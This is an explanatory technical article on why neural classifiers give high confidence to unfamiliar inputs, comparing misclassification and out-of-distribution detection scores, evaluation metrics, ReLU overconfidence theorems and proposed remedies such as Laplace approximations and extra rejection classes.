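# Why neural classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and why scores that detect their errors can fail to detect those inputs

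## The two detection tasks and the scores used for them

A neural classifier is a network that learns from labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. It also outputs a probability with each label. Engineers would like to use a low probability as a warning, so that doubtful cases go to a person. Two things can go wrong. The network can mislabel an input of the kind it trained on, or it can receive an input that fits none of its labels. A classifier of handwritten digits, given a photograph of a truck, will still pick a digit, often with a probability close to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a digit classifier was fed random noise, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

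Researchers treat these problems as two detection tasks. Misclassification detection (also called error detection or failure prediction) is the task of finding inputs that the classifier labels wrongly among in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of finding inputs that come from a different source. Each task needs a score, which is a number used to rank inputs from most to least suspect. Researchers have often used the same score for both tasks, but a score that works well on one can work badly on the other.

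### What the softmax keeps and what it discards

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential and the sum by the same factor, which cancels. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 therefore give the same probabilities, as do logits of −8, −9 and −10. Because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, they show how strong the evidence is for each animal relative to the other two, but not whether the image looks like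 any of the three. The classifier has no output for "none of these", and the three probabilities must sum to one whatever the image shows.

Multiplying the original logits by five, to get 10, 5 and 0, widens the gaps between them and raises the probability of cat to 0.993. If the gaps widen as an input moves away from the training data, as they provably do in a common family of networks, the softmax output moves towards certainty.

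*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the information that softmax loses. It compares one network's outputs on two images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The top softmax probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.998, but the network labelled one image correctly and ranked the true class of the other 27th. The negative energy, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, was 32.49 for the correctly labelled image and 14.08 for the other. Adding a constant to every logit raises the negative energy by that constant, so it retains the overall level that softmax removes. This is a single pair of images, picked to illustrate the point. Another reason for caution is that the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training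 does not directly control the overall level.

### What each task flags and what it keeps

In misclassification detection, every test input is in-distribution, and a good score flags the wrong predictions and keeps the correct ones. In OOD detection, the test mixes in-distribution and OOD inputs, and a good score flags the OOD inputs and keeps all the others, including those the network has mislabelled. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines both tasks formally and arrives at the same formula for the quality of a score. Only the label attached to each input differs. In misclassification detection it records whether the classifier failed, and in OOD detection it records whether the input is an outlier.

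Misclassification detection should flag misclassified in-distribution inputs, while OOD detection should accept them. A score that ranks these inputs as the most suspect therefore does better on the first task and worse on the second, and the best possible scores for the two tasks are in general different functions of the input. Jaeger and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the OOD protocol, because the stated purpose of most OOD detection papers is to prevent classifier failures, yet their tests reward a score for accepting some of those failures. They propose dropping misclassified in-distribution inputs from OOD tests.

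*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two ways an input can come from "a different source". In semantic shift, the category is new, as when a system trained without a bicycle class is shown a bicycle. In covariate shift, the category is familiar but something else changes, as when a system trained on daytime images runs at night. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also counts changes of style and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool the network) as covariate shift.

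New classes differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat belongs to neither class but is still an animal in a photograph, so it is a "near" OOD input. A house number is unrelated to the task, so it is "far". An ape of an unfamiliar breed still belongs to a known class, and the classifier can label it correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects and animals, using other object photographs as near OOD inputs and digits, textures and scenes as far ones. For networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the benchmark groups datasets into near and far by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so near inputs are harder there partly by construction.

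Researchers disagree about whether altered versions of known classes count as out-of-distribution (OOD). In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, because "dog" is still the right answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted speech with background noise as OOD, although people could still hear the words clearly. A detector that flags the noisy recording is therefore right under Hendrycks and Gimpel's convention and wrong under OpenOOD's.

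### AUROC and the false positive rate, on ten inputs

Suppose a network gives ten test inputs the following confidences, and low confidence means suspect.

| Inputs | Confidence | Misclassification detection | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in-distribution, correct label | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | keep | keep |
| Two in-distribution, wrong label | 0.60, 0.55 | flag | keep |
| Three OOD | 0.98, 0.85, 0.70 | not in the test | flag |

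The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random input that should be flagged gets a more suspect score than a random input that should be kept. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For misclassification detection, the wrong prediction has the lower confidence in all 2 × 5 = 10 pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is 1.

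For OOD detection, pairing each of the 3 OOD inputs with each of the 7 in-distribution inputs gives 21 pairs. The OOD input at 0.98 scores below one in-distribution input, the one at 0.85 below four, and the one at 0.70 below five. So 10 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.48, which is slightly worse than chance. The same ten scores separate mistakes from correct predictions perfectly. Much of the shortfall in OOD detection comes from the two mistakes, which score lower than every OOD input. Removing them, as Jaeger and colleagues propose, raises the AUROC to 10 out of 15, or 0.67.

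Another common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95), uses a single threshold, chosen to flag at least 95% of the inputs that should be flagged. It is the share of the other inputs that this threshold flags by mistake. With three OOD inputs, flagging at least 95% means flagging all three, which requires a threshold of 0.98. Six of the seven in-distribution inputs fall below that threshold, so the false positive rate is 86%.

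Papers differ on which inputs they count as positives. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, as in the calculation just given. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses in-distribution inputs. The threshold must then accept 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. For the ten inputs, that share is 100%, because a threshold that accepts all seven in-distribution inputs also accepts all three OOD inputs. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), also used in-distribution inputs as positives, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Swapping the roles leaves the AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable.

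The AUROC does not account for how rare the inputs to be detected are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier erred on 1.69% of its test images, and the maximum softmax probability detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.97. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged inputs that are actually errors, was only 0.48.

Jaeger and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that misclassification detection tests each classifier on its own mistakes. A training method that adds some easily spotted mistakes can therefore raise the AUROC while making the classifier less accurate. They prefer the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among the inputs the system keeps, averaged over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better. On the seven in-distribution inputs above, the error rate is two in seven if the system keeps everything and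 zero once it has dropped the two lowest-scoring inputs.

### Calibration is a separate matter

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. Good calibration doesn't imply a good ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones, or vice versa. A classifier that assigns confidence 0.8 to every input and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. One that assigns 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but is badly calibrated if half its predictions are wrong. Squaring every confidence would change the calibration but not the ranking.

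In the noise experiment, an average probability of 91% for noise was far too high as a measure of confidence. But real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the maximum softmax probability still separated digits from that noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and failure to detect them are related faults, but a network can have one without the other.

### Scores from one network

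The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. It is 0.67 in the cat example. A low value suggests an error or an unfamiliar input. The score needs no extra training or second network, and it is the standard baseline for both tasks.

Rounding can distort even this score. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and at that precision a value extremely close to one rounds to exactly one, so inputs that would otherwise have different scores tie. Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding in 82% of cases for a large pretrained image network on CIFAR-10. With 64 bits, the AUROC for misclassification detection rose from 0.86 to 0.95. If a new method beats a 32-bit baseline on a very confident network, part of its lead may come from rounding.

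Predictive entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, uses all the class probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. For probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.83 (using natural logarithms), and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Entropy and maximum softmax probability rank inputs identically when there are two classes but can rank them differently when there are more. Both depend only on the softmax output, so neither changes when the same constant is added to every logit.

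### Scores from several runs

Another family of scores measures how much a network's answer to an input would vary if training had gone a little differently. The hope is that answers will vary more where the training data constrained them less.

Deep ensembles do this directly. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, and average their probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the full training set in a different random order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with other kinds of model, made results worse in their experiments.

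Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random set of units off, and average the T outputs to get the prediction. They argue mathematically that these runs approximate draws from a distribution over plausible networks, given the training data.

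They illustrated this by rotating an image of the digit 1 step by step and running the network 100 times on each rotated image. The network's label changed from 1 to 5 to 7 as the image rotated. For the images in the middle, a single run could give 5 a very high probability, but it would not show that this probability varied across runs over nearly the whole range from zero to one.

### Splitting the uncertainty

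With several runs, predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It measures total uncertainty, and it can be high either because each run is unsure or because the runs are confident in different answers. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the usual way to separate these cases, which is to subtract the average entropy of the individual runs from the predictive entropy. The difference is the mutual information score, which measures disagreement between the runs. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits this decomposition to earlier work by Houlsby and colleagues.

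Two runs and two classes are enough to see how it behaves.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce outputs like those in the top row. More training would not remove this uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, because the image itself is ambiguous. In the middle row, each run is confident but the runs contradict each other. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it should occur where training data was thin. Predictive entropy does not distinguish these rows. Smith and Gal therefore expected mutual information to suit the detection of inputs far from the data, since it does not flag ambiguous but ordinary images. They also show that a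 cruder score, the variance of the softmax outputs across runs, approximates mutual information.

In the bottom row, all runs agree on a confident answer, so every number is low, whether the input is an easy digit or a photograph of a truck. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it is low whenever the entropy is low. These scores help detect unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that the runs disagree on them.

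### One baseline for both tasks, 2016

Researchers had worried about overconfident networks before 2016, but it was Hendrycks and Gimpel who set the two tasks side by side and offered one baseline, the maximum softmax probability, for both. They tested it on images, text and speech. Correct in-distribution predictions tended to have higher probabilities than either mistakes or OOD inputs, even where the probabilities were worthless at face value. Some of their AUROC figures:

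| Training data | Own mistakes | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.95 (photographs of scenes), 0.97 (noise) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.91 (photographs of scenes), 0.88 (noise) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 0.85 (letters in printed typefaces), 0.90 (Gaussian noise) |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 0.89 | 0.75 (five other topics) |
| Newspaper text, parts of speech | 0.96 | 0.80 (tweets), 0.61 (weblogs) |

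The two CIFAR rows show why people came to expect a good score to work for both tasks. The rest of the table fits that expectation less well. The part-of-speech tagger's probabilities separated its mistakes from its correct predictions almost perfectly but barely distinguished weblogs from newspapers. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually similar to the training text, so the 0.61 may be due as much to a hard test as to a weak score.

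It is also unclear whether the OOD tests included misclassified in-distribution examples. One passage of the paper describes the in-distribution group as the correctly classified test examples, and another describes it as all test examples. In the tests against Gaussian noise, in-distribution images make up 50% of the total for digits, 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. This share shrinks as the classifier's error rate grows, which suggests that Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the misclassified examples. If so, their OOD figures come from tests that exclude the inputs on which the two tasks conflict.

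Their speech experiments gave an early sign that softmax probabilities can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, background noise more than doubled a speech recogniser's errors, and softmax probabilities detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of at least 0.98. In another, a different network handled the same kinds of noise well, with an error rate of 29.69% on clean speech and 30.43% on distorted speech. The softmax AUROC for that network ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 depending on the noise, while an add-on module trained to recognise abnormal inputs reached 0.95 or more on every noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the lower softmax scores to the distortion having hardly hurt the classifier. The two networks differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that softmax confidence follows the risk of error, and follows unfamiliarity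 only when unfamiliar inputs cause errors.

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their score as a baseline to beat and did not argue that one score must suffice for both tasks. That expectation developed later, and recent papers criticize it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that uncertainty-based methods conflate uncertainty about a label with being OOD. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, object that even researchers who want the tasks tested together assume a single score, and propose two scores with a threshold for each. They trained the same architecture twice on CIFAR-100, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better than the standard one at detecting digits as OOD inputs but worse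 at ranking its own mistakes.

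## Theorems on confidence far from the training data

Many neural classifiers are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a classifier's confidence in a single label arbitrarily close to 100%. Later theorems extend this result to ensembles and dropout, or show that it no longer holds when the network is changed in certain ways.

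### Why a ReLU network becomes certain

For a given input, each unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. The logits then have the affine form f(x) = Vx + a, where x is the input as a list of numbers, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. There are finitely many on–off patterns, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a. Convolutions, skip connections and average or max pooling preserve this structure. So does the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

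Multiplying x by a growing number α moves it along a ray that starts at the origin, which for an image is the all-black picture. Every region is convex, meaning that the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. The gap between classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), which grows linearly with α unless the two rows give the same value on x. Take k to be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its softmax probability is

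p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−gap between k and j)).

Every gap in the sum grows without limit, so every exponential shrinks to zero and p_k tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Two different rows can still give equal values on some inputs, but those inputs form a set of zero volume, so the theorem covers "almost any" input. If two classes shared the fastest-growing row, the gap between their logits would stay constant, and they would split the probability in a fixed ratio however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. An identical pair in one region would prevent overconfidence only along the rays that end up there. Identical rows in all the outer regions would remove the overconfidence, but Hein and colleagues regard how to train such a network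 as an open question.

### A classifier with one input

One example is a classifier that takes a single number x and outputs the logits ReLU(x) for class A and ReLU(−x) for class B. For positive x the logits are x and 0, and for negative x they are 0 and −x, so A's logit minus B's always equals x. The training inputs lie between −2 and 2, with A mostly positive, B mostly negative, and some overlap around zero.

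A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax.

| Input x | Probability of A | Probability of A at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 1.00000 | 0.9933 |
| 100 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |

Along the ray, a temperature of 10 only moves the same confidence values ten times further out. It can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are more than two classes, and even then the confidence still tends to 1 along the ray.

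This small classifier also shows how one score can detect misclassifications but fail to detect OOD inputs. Its mistakes fall around zero, where the classes overlap and the confidence is near 0.5, so low confidence is a good sign of error. The highest confidence on any training input is 0.88. An input at x = 10 resembles nothing in the training data, yet its confidence is higher than that, so the AUROC for detecting such inputs as OOD is 0.

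Real networks can come close to this. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trained image classifiers on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart and then gave them noise images multiplied by 100. When softmax confidence was used to distinguish test images from this noise, the AUROC was 0.002 for handwritten digits, 0.015 for a pair of CIFAR-100 classes and 0.113 for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For house numbers, the AUROC varied widely over ten repetitions, with an average of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.42.

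In the example, the top logit at x = 1,000 is 1,000, while no training input has one above 2, so a rule that flagged unusually large logits would catch this input. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify such inputs, which is too strong if "output" includes the logits. The usual scores, however, treat larger logits as a sign of safety. Negative energy, which keeps the overall level of the logits, is log(e^x + 1) for positive x in this example. It also rises with x, so it would rank the far input as the most familiar of all.

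### Radial basis functions tend to equal probabilities

The softmax alone does not cause the certainty. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design in which each training point x_l adds a bump to the logits that fades with distance:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Here α_kl is the weight of training point l for class k, and γ sets how quickly the bumps fade. Far from all training points, every bump is close to zero, so every logit is too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

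Their theorem gives an explicit distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let α be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, Σ_l |α_rl − α_kl|. Every class probability then lies within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 when the nearest training point is more than 2.16 away. The theorem about ReLU networks gives no such distance and guarantees only that some multiplier is large enough.

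RBF networks and ReLU networks use the same softmax and training loss, but far from the training data the logits fade in RBF networks and grow in ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues called finding a class of neural networks with a guarantee similar to the one for RBF networks a very important open problem.

### Ensembles and dropout settle at a fixed score

Averaging the outputs of several networks could reduce overconfidence, because the networks may assign high confidence to different labels. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) studies this case with medical records in mind. It makes one feature, such as a laboratory value, more and more extreme while holding the others fixed, instead of multiplying the whole input. Each network has its own regions, and for each network the changing input again ends up in a region it never leaves.

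They assume that in this final region the matrix V has no zero entries, so every logit responds to every feature. This must hold for every network in the ensemble, or every dropout run, though the matrices may differ. They state that, under this assumption, four scores converge to fixed values: the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the predictive entropy and the mutual information score. They argue this by showing that the gradient of each score, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, shrinks to zero.

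As stated, the assumption is slightly too weak for that last step. Suppose two classes have logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. No entry of V is zero, but the gap between them stays at 2x₂ as x₁ grows, so the probabilities still depend on x₂. The gradient vanishes if, in addition, one class's logit grows faster than all the others. Ulmer and Cinà make a similar assumption in a separate proposition, which shows that a single network's confidence tends to 1. The scores converge along the line without either assumption, because each network's logits eventually become affine functions of the stretched feature, the softmax of such functions always converges, and the four scores depend continuously on the resulting probabilities.

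Suppose a two-class classifier is run ten times with dropout on an input so far from the training data that each run is practically certain of one class. If eight runs favour A and two favour B, the average probability of A is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. The average entropy of the single runs is zero, so predictive entropy and mutual information are both about 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Moving the input ten or a thousand times further out would not change these numbers. If all ten runs favour A, the average probability is 1, and the variance, predictive entropy and mutual information are all zero.

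The theorem treats the runs as a fixed set. In practice the runs are random, so the observed split would vary by chance around some long-run share.

Whether a score of 0.50 is enough to detect the far input depends on the scores of the other inputs. Predictive entropy would rank an evenly ambiguous training image, at 0.69, as more suspect than the far input. Mutual information is zero for such an image, so it would rank the far input as more suspect. Ulmer and Cinà argue that models meeting their conditions cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but a score that settles at a high value would still flag distant inputs. The theorem does not determine how high the score settles, which Ulmer and Cinà link to the amount of disagreement between the networks.

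Their experiments on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents are consistent with this reading. A single network, a dropout network and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. The gradient stayed large along the boundaries between classes. A boundary that runs parallel to the stretched feature violates the no-zero assumption, but this was uncommon. In one plot, about 6.3% of points had a matrix with a zero entry.

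### A spread of weights in the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig found a way to guarantee that some disagreement remains. They treat everything before the last layer as a fixed function φ(x), which turns an input into a list of features. In place of a single set of last-layer weights they use a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the predictions over it. For two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately σ(|z|), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a logit gap into a probability and

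z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far from the data, the features and the numerator grow in proportion to the distance. The variance φᵀΣφ grows with the square of the distance, so the denominator, which contains its square root, also grows in proportion to the distance, and the ratio levels off. The limiting confidence is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)), where λ_min is the variance of the weights in the direction where they vary least. Placing a Gaussian over the weights of all layers gives a similar bound, but a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to limit the confidence.

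In the one-input example, let the gap be wx for positive x, where the weight w is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. The approximate confidence is 0.70 at x = 1, 0.82 at x = 5 and 0.83 at x = 10, and it stays at 0.83 beyond that. At large x, each weight drawn from the Gaussian gives a prediction near 0 or 1, just as each dropout run did, so the exact average approaches the fraction of weights that favour the winning class. That fraction is 84%, the probability that w is positive, close to the approximation's 83%. A Gaussian with some variance in every direction always gives some probability to weights that favour the other class, whereas ten dropout runs can all happen to favour the same class.

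That share can be tiny. If the weight's variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the formula levels off at 0.9999999, which is below 1, as the theorem guarantees, but too close to 1 to signal that an input is unfamiliar.

In most of their experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian from a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where the training loss curves less. The approximation needs no retraining, and under the two-class formula it leaves every predicted label unchanged. For the two-class networks tested on uniform noise multiplied by 100, the average confidence on the noise fell from about 99–100% to between 51% and 68%, and the AUROC rose to at least 0.93. This test favours the method, because they had tuned the width of the Gaussian partly on uniform noise.

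The proof covers only two classes and relies on the approximation above. In tests with more classes, on noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method worked almost perfectly for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. It failed for handwritten digits, where confidence on the noise stayed at 99.9% and the AUROC was 0.096. A Gaussian over all layers lowered the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973.

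In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining overconfidence to the quadratic growth of the variance. They add a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, so z shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1/K. In the one-input example, adding x³ to the variance lowers the confidence to 0.62 at x = 10 and to 0.54 at x = 100. Their proof covers any number of classes, but it also relies on approximating the averaged prediction.

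### An extra class that dominates far away

An extra output for "none of these", trained on unrelated images, may not have the largest logit far from the training data. If its logit is affine in the outer regions like the others, another class's logit may grow faster along a given ray.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) solves this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the last-layer features, with positive weights. The squares grow faster than the features, so the extra logit eventually exceeds all the others. The paper proves that no original class can then have a limiting confidence of 1, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition on identical rows like the one in the original theorem, it also proves that the extra class has the highest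 confidence far enough along almost any ray.

The extra class can remain less probable than the known classes until the input is very far from the training data. Suppose the one-input classifier has an extra class with logit 0.1x² − 5. At x = 10 this logit is 5, while the logit of A is 10, so the classifier still gives A a probability of 0.993. The extra class overtakes A at about x = 13.7, and at x = 20 it has practically all the probability. The crossing point depends on training, and Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on an auxiliary set of OOD images.

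In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) use a separate small network to estimate the probability q that an input is in-distribution. The final probability of each class is q times the classifier's own probability, plus (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. They force all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. ReLU features are never negative, so as they grow along a ray, the small network's output tends to minus infinity. Then q tends to zero and the probability of every class tends to 1/K. The proof requires the features to change along the ray, which held in every case Meinke et al. checked.

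### Images lie in a bounded box

All these theorems describe inputs of unlimited size, but the pixel values of an image lie in a fixed range, say from 0 to 1. Multiplying an image that contains a fully white pixel by anything above 1 takes it out of that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images. To measure how far out the effect begins, they multiplied random noise by growing numbers until a normally trained classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Training against noise raised the median for all but CIFAR-100, but did not eliminate the effect.

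They then clipped the multiplied noise back to the range from 0 to 1, and on each dataset at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. The construction can therefore produce meaningless images that have valid pixel values and still receive high confidence. These images are unusual, however, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with darker specks.

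Most OOD images have pixel values in the same range as the training images, as when a digit classifier is shown a photograph of a truck. The ray through the photograph may cross many more regions before it reaches its last one, and the theorem applies only in that last region. It therefore doesn't determine the classifier's confidence on the truck, or whether that confidence is higher or lower than on a typical digit, which is the comparison the AUROC measures.

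The same limit applies to the remedies. Meinke and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.777, and their network, which has a provable guarantee, reached 0.766. Used alone, the small network that estimates q did worse than chance on smoothed noise images, with an AUROC of 0.296, even though its estimate provably falls to zero far enough from the data. It also had to meet a demanding robustness requirement, which may have reduced its accuracy. Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) uses a density model of the data to make a ReLU classifier's probabilities nearly equal beyond an explicit distance. Meinke and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because earlier tests had found no advantage over ordinary training on outlier images, except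 for inputs very far from the data.

The cubic-variance method of Kristiadi and colleagues helped somewhat on real images after they extended it to the network's hidden layers. For CIFAR-100 networks, averaged over five OOD datasets, the false positive rate at 95% true positives fell from 69.5% to 65.8%, and to 63.0% when they also used noise images for tuning. The method rules out certainty at infinity, but the detector still misclassified most of the inputs that this measure counts.

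The original theorem does not cover networks with layer normalisation. This rescales the activations for each input to a standard size, so the logits stay bounded however large the input is. Rashid and colleagues point out that the confidence of such networks cannot approach 1 in the limit. It can still be very high, since a gap of 10 between the logits of two classes gives a confidence of 0.99995. Batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded for the training data but not for inputs far from it.

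Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 of them grew without bound on both sides of that range, much as those of ReLU networks do. These networks had a single input and no softmax, so the experiment makes it plausible, but does not establish, that logit gaps widen in GELU classifiers.

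Confidence can also fall away from the training data. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, found on eight datasets that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards a constant prediction as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is roughly the best prediction a network could make without using the input, so equally common classes get equal probabilities. The finding is consistent with the ReLU theorem, because a network can lose confidence at moderate distances and regain it further out. In a two-class example from Rashid and colleagues, the confidence of a network trained on outliers first falls as inputs leave the data, then becomes high again far away.

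## Experiments on what makes real networks overconfident

The ReLU theorem describes inputs that grow without limit, which real images cannot do. Hein and colleagues tested ordinary unfamiliar images by measuring mean maximum confidence, the maximum softmax probability averaged over a set of images. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100 images. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give 10%. Their digit network averaged 99.1% on digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters and 65.4% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

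So the networks were far too confident on unfamiliar images, but less confident than they were on familiar ones. An explanation has to account for both facts, because softmax scores can detect unfamiliar images only to the extent that confidence drops on them.

### Cross-entropy rewards ever larger logits

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, this equals log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The predicted label is correct whenever g is positive, but the loss keeps falling as g grows, from 0.127 at g = 2 to 0.0067 at g = 5 and 0.000045 at g = 10, and it never reaches zero.

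Doubling the weights and constants of a network's last layer doubles every gap between logits without changing any label. Once the network labels every training example correctly, this doubling also lowers the loss on every example. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, but more and more weakly, because the slope of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. In practice, the gaps stop growing when training stops or when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, balances the push.

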